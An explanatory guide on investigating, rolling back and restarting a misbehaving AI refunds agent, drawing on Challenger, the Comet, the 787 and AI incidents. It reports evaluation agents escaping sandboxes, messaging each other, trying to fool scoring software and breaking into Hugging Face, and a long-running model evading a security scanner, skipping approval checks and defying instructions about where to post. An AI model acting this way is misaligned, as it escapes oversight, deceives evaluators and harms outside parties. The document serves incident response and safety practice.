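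This took some of the company's best engineers off other work for a week, and few retailers could do that for every odd count. But the method works on a smaller scale. One engineer who spends two days checking five possible causes will learn more than a whole department that has only agreed to keep watching.

### How a tolerated oddity becomes normal

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its rocket boosters, past rubber seals called O-rings. Engineers had advised against launching below 53°F, and the temperature that morning was 36°F.

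According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan learned from the archives that NASA managers had consistently followed a clear procedure in making their decisions, rather than knowingly breaking the rules as she had expected. She called this pattern the normalization of deviance. People accept a departure from expected behavior once, nothing terrible happens, and they gradually come to expect the departure.

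The shuttle's O-rings had been eroding for years. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how the pattern of evidence made this seem acceptable. Flights with less damage or none often followed a flight with damage, which convinced engineers that they had fixed the problem. Some incidents were so unusual that nobody expected them to happen again. Eventually erosion became so common that it looked like a sign that the shuttle was working as predicted. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that NASA waived its requirements for the seals instead of stopping flights to redesign the joint.

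All of this could happen with the refunds agent. The team might relax when the count falls to 24 one day, or dismiss a bizarre session as a one-off. After a month at 38 a day, they might see 45 as a small rise from normal, even though it is more than double the original figure.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, criticized this reasoning in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. On one flight the erosion had reached a third of the depth at which a ring failed in a test, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The rings were not designed to erode, so "erosion was a clue that something was wrong". Nobody understood why the damage varied from flight to flight, and a run of successful flights couldn't show that the next one would stay within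 the same limit.

More review didn't help, because the senior reviewers relied on analysis from the same project teams that had judged the erosion safe. A manager who extends a watch based on a report from the team that proposed the watch is in much the same position. After losing a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, NASA set up a center to re-examine recurring anomalies that engineers had judged harmless. Vaughan questioned whether the center would have enough clout to reverse long-established judgments.

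Johann Rehberger applies the idea to AI systems in an essay that Willison (2025) recommends in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Willison shares the worry that people will neglect prompt injection until it causes a headline-grabbing loss.

An oddity in one model can persist in later ones. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. This didn't seem alarming, and the company moved on. A larger rise with GPT-5.4 prompted another investigation, described in OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). OpenAI found that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". The company had unknowingly given high rewards for metaphors about creatures when training that personality, and the habit had spread to responses that didn't use it.

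OpenAI had already started training GPT-5.5 when it found the cause, and the new model picked up the goblin habit too. The company had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress it. The goblins harmed nobody, and stopping ChatGPT over them in November would have been unreasonable. But the November check measured the rise without finding its source, and a more harmful habit could have spread the same way.

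### Most anomalies are harmless

Someone at the retailer will object that the company could never run an agent if it worried about every oddity. This is a strong objection. The shuttle had anomalies on many parts on every mission, so grounding it for each one would have ended the program. NASA did halt flights for clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. NIST expects organisations to face far more suspicious events than people can review, and says that anomalies may be benign or malicious. The retailer already expects about one false alarm a week.

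Challenger is also a biased example. People rarely write books about anomalies that engineers tolerated for ten years without consequence, so we can't tell from this case how often tolerating an anomaly ends badly. Vaughan warns that, in hindsight, people notice the mistakes that were made and overlook the ones that were avoided.

So the objection justifies leaving the agent running, but not ignoring the anomaly. If a brief watch takes an engineer four hours, 52 false alarms a year would take 208 hours, or about five working weeks. The retailer can spare that time and reserve the full-time squads for anomalies that could do serious harm.

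The retailer will also have to live with some oddities nobody has explained. Suppose the agent has started calling customers "friend" in about 3% of sessions, and two days of work haven't shown why. The retailer can accept this, but it should record the 3%, who accepted it, and what would reopen the case, such as a rise to 6%. The acceptance should lapse after three months unless someone not involved in the original decision renews it. It should also lapse whenever the agent gets a new model or a new permission, because the engineers judged the habit harmless in an agent that could do less.

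## Rolling back to an earlier version

If the needless lookups increased soon after an update, the retailer can roll the agent back to the previous version, even before anyone knows what was wrong with the update. The retailer can also run the older version in restricted mode.

### Restoring the service first

Site reliability engineers, who keep large online services running, learn to restore a service before looking for the cause of a failure. *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter in Google's book on site reliability engineering, tells engineers in a major outage to ignore the instinct to find the cause first. It compares them to pilots, whose first job in an emergency is to fly the plane. Engineers should still save logs and other evidence while they restore the service.

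Rollback is a common way to restore a service because many failures follow a change. Google Cloud attributes most problems in production systems to changes, such as a new program, new settings, or a change in another service the system depends on. *Reliable releases and rollbacks* (Hilton, 2017) describes Google's practice, in which a team that reasonably suspects its new release of causing a problem rolls it back before investigating. Teams do not treat the rollback as an attack on whoever wrote the code.

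The alternative is to release a quick repair, which engineers call rolling forward. Hilton warns that people make mistakes when they write code under pressure, and says hurried repairs at Google have repeatedly failed or made things worse. If the retailer hastily added a prompt line forbidding second records, it would be running an untested combination.

The rule depends on having a known good version. For the retailer, this means a version whose sessions people have checked and whose usual number of needless lookups, about 20 a day, is on record. The rollback also has to work. Hilton recommends practising one every few weeks while nothing is wrong, because an engineer who finds a broken rollback script then can return to the current version.

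Restoring the service can also make people stop investigating too soon. Google's *Incident Response* describes a 2017 release that made Google Home speakers fetch voice-recognition files about 50 times too often. A developer noticed and halted the release at 25% of users. The team blamed a bug it already knew about, raised the servers' limit on requests, and resumed the release. Errors appeared, so the team raised the limit again. When the release reached everyone, users lost half their requests until a third increase stopped the errors. Each increase worked, but the team could prevent a recurrence only after it found the real cause.

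### What belongs in one version

An agent's behavior depends on several parts, which different people may change at different times. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) lists the model's weights, system prompts, the retrieval pipeline, misuse filters, model settings, hardware and serving software. The retailer controls only some of these, but it can save those together under one release number.

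| Part | What to save | What can go wrong if only the other parts go back |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The dated version and its settings | The old prompt has a different effect on the new model |
| Prompt | The full text the model receives, including lines that other software adds | The new prompt mentions a tool that the old version lacks |
| Tools | Code, descriptions and output format | The old prompt expects a field that the new tool doesn't return |
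| Retrieval index (the documents the agent can search) | The documents and search settings | The old agent still reads a faulty or malicious help page |
| Memory | A dated copy | The old agent follows habits that the new one stored |
| Permissions | The limits and credentials for each tool | The old agent has access it was never tested with |

A deployer can't roll back some parts of a system without also rolling back others. Suppose an update makes the search tool return customer numbers in a new format that the old prompt can't handle. Hilton's solution for databases would work here too. The retailer first releases a prompt that accepts both formats and changes nothing else, then updates the tool, and then adds features that use the new format. If the last step fails, the retailer can return to the previous prompt without rolling back the tool.

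The retailer should make an exception for permissions and apply the old or the current one, whichever is narrower. The limit of one record per order is a recent change, so restoring all of last month's settings would remove it. The retailer should also cancel approvals that the agent has already used. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, warns that a restart can restore authority the agent has already used. For example, if a manager approved one $400 refund on Monday, a session restored from Monday could contain that approval even if the agent has since issued the refund.

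### What a rollback cannot restore

Returning to an earlier version changes what the agent does next, but it doesn't undo most of what the agent has already done. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exactly undoing an action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its operator must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change.

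An order that the agent wrongly marked as refunded can meet all three conditions. A payment fails the second because the money is in someone else's account, and an email to the wrong customer fails the third. Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 agent tools on a five-level scale. Of the 203 above the lowest level, they put 115 in the highest, which includes anything that sends content to outsiders. These ratings are provisional. A later review covered 148 ratings, most of them suggested by an AI, and agreed with only 75.

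Sometimes the deployer can compensate for an action it can't undo. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of following a mistaken notification with a cancellation message, but counts a completed financial settlement as irreversible. The retailer can ask a customer to return an overpayment, though the customer may refuse.

Restoring data can also erase legitimate changes. Waghmare and Sufi edited test files, added legitimate changes by a second writer, and then restored the saved copies. The restored files matched the originals, so the second writer's changes were lost. If the retailer restored a three-day-old order database to correct 40 wrong entries, it would lose the legitimate updates from about 30,000 sessions. It should restore only the wrong entries that nobody has changed since the agent did, and have a person check the other wrong entries.

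An agent's memory is harder to roll back. Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) note in *ChronoMem* that most agents add to their memory or overwrite it without keeping earlier versions. Their system saves a copy of the whole memory after every change, so an operator can return to any earlier version. Restoring Monday's copy would remove a false note that an attacker planted on Tuesday, but also the new address a customer gave on Wednesday. Restoring the copy from just before the anomaly appeared would fail if the attacker planted the note a month before using it, because that copy would contain the note too.

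A rollback can repeat an action. If the retailer restores a session to a point before a payment, the restored session may have no record of that payment, and the agent could pay again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that several recent studies found this problem in systems that restore saved sessions without recording which outside actions have already happened. The unique refund reference described earlier would stop the second payment, but a second email would still go out.

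### When the old model has changed or gone

The retailer may also be unable to return to the old model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* says that the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and that requests to the model fail after the retirement date. If a retailer switched models in the spring, the old one could therefore be unavailable by autumn.

An old model that is still available may have changed while keeping the same name. Ristea and Mavroudis examined 69,600 records of the configuration label that OpenAI attaches to responses, covering six model names over two months. They judged none of the names, including those of dated versions, stable enough to identify a particular system. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* found no suspected changes on the 19 OpenAI endpoints it monitored. Both results could be right, because a company can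 change its servers with little effect on the answers, and the tracking study used a threshold high enough to miss small shifts.

That study did find 37 suspected changes elsewhere, an average of 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, a model would have about a 10% chance of changing during a six-week investigation. Two hosting companies declined to give details when the researchers asked about suspected changes. Nearly all the changes affected models with publicly available weights, so an open model is guaranteed to stay the same only if the deployer also controls the copy that runs.

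Before relying on the old version, the retailer can replay last month's 10,000 sessions through the restored system and check whether the count of needless lookups is still near 20. If the count is 38, the retailer no longer knows that this version is good, even though it has the right name.

### Rollback as a test

A rollback also provides evidence about the cause. Suppose the retailer rolls back before running any other test, keeps the agent in restricted mode, and counts attempted lookups. The engineers start with the same probabilities as before and estimate how likely the rise is to stop if each cause is the true one. The last two columns show the probabilities after applying Bayes' rule to each result.

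| Cause | Before | Chance that the rise stops | Probability if it stops | Probability if it continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | 55% | 80% | 81% | 24% |
| Attack | 20% | 30% | 11% | 30% |
| Data shift | 20% | 5% | 2% | 41% |
| Misalignment | 5% | 60% | 6% | 4% |

If the rise stops, something in the update probably contributed to it, but that doesn't prove there was a bug. The update may have included a model that takes more shortcuts. It may also have added something an attacker could exploit, such as a search tool that accepts broader queries. In that case, the attacker is still there and may look for another way in. Misalignment is about as likely as it was before.

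If the rise continues, the engineers should look more closely at the incoming requests and at possible attacks. They shouldn't rule out a bug, because the older version may have it too. A search filter could have been broken for a year without anyone noticing until gift returns increased. The fault could also be in something the rollback didn't change, such as the provider's servers. In another case from Google's *Incident Response*, customers in Europe couldn't create new computing clusters for 6 hours and 40 minutes. A corrupt file in a storage system caused the problem, and an engineer had already worked out from the timing that the day's release wasn't the cause.

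To find out which part of an update caused the rise, the engineers can put the changes back in a test environment. If one of eight changes is responsible, they could find it in three replays by restoring four changes, replaying the sessions, and halving the remaining candidates each time. If the rise appears whenever they restore that change and disappears whenever they remove it, they have much stronger evidence than one rollback can give. Halving can fail if the rise occurs only when two changes are present together.

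### Rolling back half the traffic

Comparing the days before and after a rollback can mislead, because other things change at the same time. If the gift season ends on the day of the rollback, the count will fall whatever caused the anomaly. Google's *Canarying Releases* therefore recommends running two versions side by side. Engineers usually do this to test a new release on a small share of traffic, called the canary, while the rest serves as the control group. The retailer can do the reverse and send some of its customers back to the old version.

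Suppose the deployer randomly assigns half its customers to each version, so that each handles 5,000 sessions a day. The new version should attempt about 19 needless lookups a day. The old one should attempt about 10 if the update caused the rise, and about 19 if it didn't. If the update was the cause, the difference after one day would be only about 1.7 standard deviations, but after four days the totals would be about 76 and 40, which differ by 3.3 standard deviations. If only 5% of sessions went back to the old version, getting equally strong evidence would take about two weeks.

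The retailer should assign each customer, rather than each session, to a version, so that someone who writes twice gets the same one both times. However, if an attacker uses a single account, all of that attacker's sessions will fall in one group and could make that version look worse. The engineers should check whether a few accounts explain any difference between the versions. The two versions also need separate memories, or the old agent may read what the new one has stored. Google warns that a faulty canary can affect the control group through systems they share.

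A partial rollback leaves half the customers on the suspect version. With an unrestricted agent, this could cause up to $1,360 an hour of expected harm that a full rollback might have prevented, or about $131,000 over four days. In restricted mode, that harm would be at most $68 an hour, or about $6,500 over four days. When a fault could do serious harm despite the restrictions, the retailer should roll back all customers and compare the versions using saved sessions.

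### GPT-4o in April 2025

A company can roll back a model before it fully understands a fault, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update made the model excessively flattering. It also endorsed users' doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

Before OpenAI launched the model, some expert testers felt vaguely uneasy about it, and some worried about its tone. But the automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no launch test that specifically measured flattery. It released the model and later called this the wrong decision.

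The user trial was a weak check on this fault. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training rewards and also used such ratings as one of the measures in its trials, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in a trial.

OpenAI released the update on April 24 and 25, watched early use over the weekend, and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began a full rollback. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. MacRumors' *ChatGPT's Excessive Flattery Prompts OpenAI to Roll Back Update* (2025) reports that free users got the old version back first, while paying subscribers were still waiting on Tuesday.

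A prompt change is a sensible first step when a rollback takes a day, but an improvement on Monday could then come from either the prompt change or the rollback. A retailer whose rollback is that slow should also restrict its agent first. At the earlier rates, 24 hours would cost about $65,000 with the agent unrestricted and $13,000 in restricted mode.

OpenAI's first explanation, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its fuller account on May 2 described several changes that together may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. OpenAI still called this an early assessment. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) compared the second post to a good report on a service outage, though he had found the first thin.

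OpenAI promised to treat problems of behavior and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the measurements look good. It also planned to test for flattery, offer an early trial to users who want to give feedback, and announce even subtle updates. The announcements would help deployers most, because an engineer who knows that the provider changed the model the day before an anomaly has a much better chance of explaining it.

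### Grok in May and July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok, which replies to posts on the social network X, had two faults in its instructions within two months. In the first, someone changed its prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14 to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. VentureBeat quotes xAI's statement that the change was unauthorized and broke its internal policies. This caused the "white genocide" replies described earlier. heise's *Manipulation of the system prompt* reports that users noticed them and that the problem was over within a few hours.

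Neowin (2025) reports that the person who made the edit had bypassed xAI's existing review process for prompt changes, and that xAI didn't name the person. xAI promised to publish its prompts, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

Restoring an old prompt doesn't stop whoever changed it from doing so again. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) recounts that xAI had already blamed an employee's unapproved prompt change in February for making Grok ignore some sources critical of Elon Musk and Donald Trump. After a rollback, a deployer should also find out who could have made the change and remove any access they don't need.

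The July fault came from software that supplied instructions to the model. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, an update to this software restored instructions that xAI had retired, and Grok began posting antisemitic remarks and praising Hitler. According to xAI's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company noticed the problem on the morning of July 8 and began investigating at once, but the update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. That would put the shutdown at around 3 p.m., so Grok kept posting for at least three hours after the company noticed the problem.

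xAI's engineers then tested the instructions separately and identified three harmful lines. These told Grok not to fear offending people, to match the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging. The company published this explanation late on Friday, July 11, and said it had removed the old code and restructured the system.

The retailer should save the full text that reaches the model, because a check of the main prompt alone could miss a fault like this one. The July case also shows that rollbacks can be risky, because old instructions caused the harm. Before restoring a prompt from last year, an engineer should find out why the company stopped using it.

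### Claude Code in 2026

The three changes that damaged Anthropic's coding agent in the spring of 2026 were harder to reverse because they overlapped. Anthropic rolled back two of them and repaired the third. On April 7 it restored the default amount of reasoning, which it had lowered because long delays made the program seem frozen. But the bug that deleted stored reasoning stayed active for three more days. Someone who judged the first rollback by whether all the complaints stopped could have wrongly concluded that the lower default hadn't contributed to the problem.

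Anthropic could reverse the default because users had told it what they disliked, and it reversed the prompt change as soon as a test showed a drop in quality. With the bug, it first had to find out which change was responsible. The faulty change had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Anthropic later gave the faulty code and the surrounding code to two of its models, and Opus 4.7 found the bug while the older Opus 4.6 didn't. The company now plans to use more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality, which would also leave a comparison group if one of them goes wrong.

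### How long action and explanation took

The table measures time from the day each fault went live. "Action" means the first step that reduced the problem, and "explanation" means the company's fullest public account.

| Case | Fault began | Time to action | Time to explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattery | April 24, 2025 | 3 days | 8 days |
| Grok, changed prompt | May 14, 2025 | A few hours | 1–2 days |
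| Grok, retired instructions | July 7, 2025 | 16 hours | 4 days |
| Claude Code, less reasoning | March 4, 2026 | 34 days | 50 days |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | March 26, 2026 | 15 days | 28 days |
| Claude Code, shorter answers | April 16, 2026 | 4 days | 7 days |

Anthropic's infrastructure bugs of 2025 fit the slower pattern. The first fix came after about four weeks and the explanation after about six. The companies acted fastest when anyone could see the fault. Grok's posts were public and outrageous, while slight memory lapses in a coding agent are easy to mistake for normal variation. The retailer's needless lookups are even less visible, so it will probably take longer to notice the increase than to reverse it.

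The explanation times are upper limits, because a company may understand a fault well before it publishes anything. An early explanation can also be incomplete. xAI published its explanation quickly in May, but heise notes that the company didn't explain how someone had gained such extensive access to the prompt.

A recent change caused the problem in all six cases, and those are the problems rollback fixes best. Companies have little reason to publish rollbacks that made no difference, so these cases probably make rollback look more reliable than it is. The retailer should decide before rolling back how long it will wait for a result. If the count is still near 38 after one full day, for example, the engineers should look for the cause in the incoming requests and at the provider.

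## Restarting when the cause is still unknown

Whether the retailer has paused its refunds agent or only restricted it, someone will soon ask to have it working normally again. A full pause costs $1,500 an hour in human cover, or $36,000 a day. The decision is fairly easy if the engineers have found and repaired the fault. It is harder if they have spent a week on tests and still can't explain why the needless lookups rose. The retailer then has to decide what the engineers must show before the agent runs normally again.

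Removing the cause means repairing whatever produced the anomaly, such as a broken search filter. Removing the symptom only makes the anomaly disappear from the log. For example, an agent might follow a prompt line forbidding second lookups but get the same details through another tool. Limiting the consequence means reducing the damage the fault can do if it returns, for instance by limiting the database to releasing one record per session.

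Engineers who don't know the cause can't show that they have removed it, and a log with no new anomalies looks the same whether they have fixed the fault or hidden it. But they can directly test a limit on what the system can do by trying to get the system to exceed it.

### Two aircraft that flew again

The Comet, built by the British company de Havilland, was the first jet airliner to carry passengers. On January 10, 1954, a Comet belonging to the airline BOAC broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing all 35 people aboard. BOAC suspended its Comet services and set up a committee with de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, which advised the government on whether aircraft were fit to fly.

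According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955), the committee considered vibrating control surfaces, structural failure in a gust, faulty controls, metal fatigue, a burst window panel and an engine fire as possible causes, and thought fire was the most likely. Engineers made many modifications, and the Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, told the minister that these would cover "every possibility that imagination has suggested". He also said that nobody had established a definite reason for the accident.

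Passenger flights resumed on March 23. On April 8, another Comet broke up near Naples at a similar stage of its climb from Rome, killing 21 people.

The investigators eventually traced the Elba crash to fatigue in the pressurized cabin, and concluded that the same explanation probably applied to Naples. Before the restart, the committee had worried about fatigue mainly in the wing, where cracks had appeared on a prototype under test. De Havilland's senior designers had no doubts about the cabin, because a test section of it had survived about 18,000 pressurizations. The FAA's case study *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains why that test was misleading. Before that test, De Havilland had pressurized the same section to twice its working pressure, which hardened the metal at the corners of the squarish windows and made it more resistant to fatigue. The Comets in service had never had that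 treatment. The one that crashed near Elba had made 1,290 pressurized flights, and the one near Naples only 900.

The Boeing 787 also returned to service before investigators had finished explaining its fault. On January 7, 2013, a lithium-ion battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked in Boston. Nine days later, the same model of battery failed on another 787, which made an emergency landing in Japan. The FAA grounded the American fleet and let it fly again in April with a modified battery system.

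The NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), the American accident investigators' report on the Boston fire, describes the changes. Boeing made battery cells less likely to fail and added insulation to make a failure less likely to spread to other cells. It also sealed the battery in a steel enclosure, with a duct to carry heat and gases out of the aircraft.

The NTSB adopted its report 19 months after the 787 returned to service, and gave the probable cause as a short circuit inside one cell. Investigators had found manufacturing flaws and heating that could lead to a short circuit, but the NTSB didn't identify what produced this one in its statement of probable cause. Boeing had planned for another battery failure, and *B788, Boston MA USA, 2013*, a summary of the investigation, notes that the main battery of another Japan Airlines 787 failed in January 2014, about nine months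 after flights resumed.

The Comet's modifications dealt with the failures that the committee had imagined, but did not protect passengers from one it had not. The 787's enclosure was designed to contain a battery failure whether debris, heat or something else caused it.

Boeing's engineers could enclose the battery because they knew the trouble was there. In early 1954, nobody knew which part of the Comet had failed, and it's hard to see what could protect passengers from a cabin bursting at 27,000 feet. A system like that should stay out of service until investigators find the cause.

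The refunds agent is more like the 787. The retailer may not know why the agent opens strangers' records, but it knows which tools the agent can use to leak details or lose money, so it can limit the agent's use of the customer database, the payment service and outgoing messages.

### OpenAI's restart on July 7

OpenAI stopped and restarted a set of evaluations before the agents running in them broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents worked in separate sandboxes, without permission to use the internet or contact one another. They could download software from an internal package service, and some began using that service to leave each other messages and reach the internet.

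The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report and the summary that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | How OpenAI responded |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–26 | Agents start leaving one another messages and reach the internet | An internal team notices both in late May |
| June 27 | A security tool detects scanning inside the research network | Responders trace it to an evaluation and find a message board, but on-call staff say the run need not stop |
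| July 4 | Heavy agent activity makes the package service unavailable | A monitoring alert on July 5 starts an investigation |
| July 5–6 | Responders find signs that someone has taken administrator control of the service | They revoke the agents' credentials, block the known weakness and rebuild the service |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations resume | |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board | OpenAI doesn't detect the activity until July 19 |
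| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | OpenAI contacts it the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| July 19 | A security tool detects unusual account activity at OpenAI | Responders begin stopping the evaluation |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI informs Hugging Face and blocks the evaluation completely |
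| July 21 | | OpenAI announces its involvement |
| July 23–29 | | OpenAI shuts down work using the main model and its close relatives, including a version it had missed at first |

The July 7 restart was reasonable by the ordinary standards of computer security. The responders had found a specific weakness, blocked it, and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But they had not changed the behavior that led agents to look for such weaknesses.

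OpenAI says the leaders of the July 5 response didn't know about the message board or recognize the significance of the agents' communication. An internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, and on-call responders had come across a message board in June. The people deciding whether to restart needed both observations. Closing a gap in the agents' restrictions is a good reason to restart if that gap was the whole problem, but the company should expect agents to find another if they have been getting around their restrictions for six weeks.

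In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), of the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, examined what the agents did after the restart. They found that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

They concluded that impossible tasks had driven agents to search widely for ways to cheat. The agents also wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers, so they kept looking for ways to fool it even after they had the answers. OpenAI found that 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

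Repairing the package service didn't address those tasks. The main model had also been in training while an earlier message board existed, and rebuilding the service couldn't remove what the model had learned. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) likewise reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents.

We can't judge from the outside investigation whether OpenAI's later repairs are sufficient. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's response, its safeguards and the origins of the behavior in training. Wijk and colleagues couldn't run the main model, and they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, although agents using that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but couldn't rule them out. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*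 reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents and to be able to run the models involved.

OpenAI was more cautious after July 19. It restored work one type at a time, with conditions on network access, prompts, monitoring and review. In late August its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence about the models' behavior.

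In preliminary tests, OpenAI also found that the prompt and software it uses for customers could reduce the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. But a hundredth of 700 attacking agents is seven, so OpenAI would still need barriers that work when an agent misbehaves.

### Restoring a long-running model

Within a few weeks of the July 7 restart, OpenAI also restored access to an internal model it had paused because of the model's behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the model, which the company designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, it did things the existing tests had not caught.

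In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub. So the model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and posted the results publicly on GitHub. In another case, it split a login credential in two to get it past a security scanner.

OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from the failures. It had noticed that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this model to remember them better. It also built a monitor that follows the whole session, because a series of acceptable steps can add up to something the user would never approve. The monitor can pause the session and prompt the user to review it.

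OpenAI then replayed a small set of cases in which the model had misbehaved, this time with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low-severity. It restored limited access and, several weeks later, reported no serious evasion of the safeguards.

Some faults remained. The model unnecessarily launched a coding session with a setting that skips approval checks. It connected to other running machines without a good reason, and tried and failed to reach some that belonged to other employees. When its commands froze, it issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on that machine, but that command timed out.

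"Low severity" seems too mild for that last case. A deployer should judge a near miss by what would have happened if the command had worked. OpenAI also doesn't say how many cases it replayed or what share the safeguards caught, so it's hard to judge how strong the evidence was.

Even so, this restart was better than the one on July 7. OpenAI tested the behavior that had caused the pause, restored access to a limited group, and kept monitoring the model. OpenAI didn't need a single explanation for everything the model had done.

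### A restart test for the refunds agent

The retailer can use these cases to write its own restart test. It should do this before anyone asks to restart, when there is less pressure to make the test easy.

| Requirement | What it could mean for the refunds agent |
|---|---|
| A bound on harm | Whatever the cause, the first day can expose at most 300 customers' details and lose at most $30,000 |
| A replay | Sessions that used to produce needless lookups no longer do, or the new limits block them |
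| A small first group | The agent handles 300 sessions on the first day |
| A tripwire | Software pauses the agent after one forbidden act, or after four sessions in a day with an attempted needless lookup |
| A separate approver | Someone who doesn't run the agent or answer for its refund times approves the restart |
| A date to revisit the cause | The approver reviews the open question after 30 days |

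The tools themselves have to limit the harm, because even in a small group, an agent with access to the whole customer database could export it in a single session. Suppose the database releases only the record attached to the order, and the payment service blocks any refund above $100 and any second refund in the same session. In 300 sessions, the agent could expose at most 300 customers' details and pay out at most $30,000 in wrong refunds. At full traffic, the same limits would allow $1 million in wrong refunds a day, so the retailer needs a new ceiling each time it enlarges the group.

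Someone also has to test the limits under bad conditions. Boeing had assumed that a short circuit would affect only one battery cell and wouldn't cause a fire, and its safety assessment didn't consider what would happen if that was wrong. The NTSB found that the battery's manufacturer had not tested it under the most severe conditions possible in service, and that the test battery differed from the final design. The retailer could run a realistic test by giving someone the agent's credentials and a day to try to get a second record out of the database.

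The replay needs to include the old system for comparison. OpenAI warns that its model won't necessarily repeat an unwanted action in a replay, partly because of randomness and partly because engineers can't reconstruct the original conditions perfectly. If the old version of the refunds agent doesn't misbehave in the replay either, a clean result from the new version is no evidence that the problem is fixed.

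The less often the old version fails, the more clean runs the engineers need. In the earlier example, the agent opened the wrong record in 30 of 50 reruns of one session. If nothing had changed, five reruns would all be clean only about 1% of the time. For a session that goes wrong in 10% of reruns, the engineers would need 29 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%. They should test the exact model, prompt and tools that will go live, or they could repeat de Havilland's mistake of testing something sturdier than the version in service.

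### What 300 clean sessions show

Suppose the agent gets through its first 300 sessions without a needless lookup. It would be natural to conclude that the problem has gone, but this is very weak evidence. If a fault occurs independently in a share p of sessions, the chance of seeing none in n sessions is

(1 − p)^n

With 300 sessions, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so the clean run rules out rates above roughly 1% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. (The limit is approximately 3/n.) At full traffic, a 1% rate would mean 100 needless lookups a day, more than the 38 that started the investigation.

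An unrepaired agent, still making needless lookups in 0.38% of sessions, would have a 32% chance of a clean first day. A healthy agent, at the old rate of 0.2%, would have a 55% chance. So a clean first day is only 1.7 times as likely from a healthy agent as from an unrepaired one.

The retailer needs about 10,000 sessions to tell those rates apart reliably, as it did for the original replay. At 300 a day, that would take more than a month, and human cover for the remaining customers would cost about $1.15 million. Going from 300 sessions on the first day to 1,000 on the second, 3,000 on the third and all 10,000 on the fourth would cut that cost to about $93,000 over the first three days. The retailer should move to the next step only if the limits have held and the tripwire hasn't gone off.

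Clean sessions are even less useful for ruling out rare disasters. To rule out a bulk leak that happens once in 100,000 sessions, the retailer would need about 300,000 clean sessions, which is 30 days of full traffic. It can't wait for that evidence before restarting, so it has to rely on the limits.

Before the 787 entered service, Boeing put too much weight on its battery supplier's clean record. The supplier had about 14,000 similar industrial cells in use, with no reported failures. Partly on that basis, Boeing estimated that a 787 battery would vent gas from a cell about once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries did so before the fleet had flown 52,000 hours, nearly 400 times the predicted rate.

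With the same 3/n approximation, no failures among 14,000 cells could still mean that about one cell in 4,700 fails over a similar period of use. Each 787 has 16 of these cells in its two batteries, so at that rate about one aircraft in 290 would have a cell fail. The supplier's analysis also didn't compare how the industrial cells and the aircraft cells would be used.

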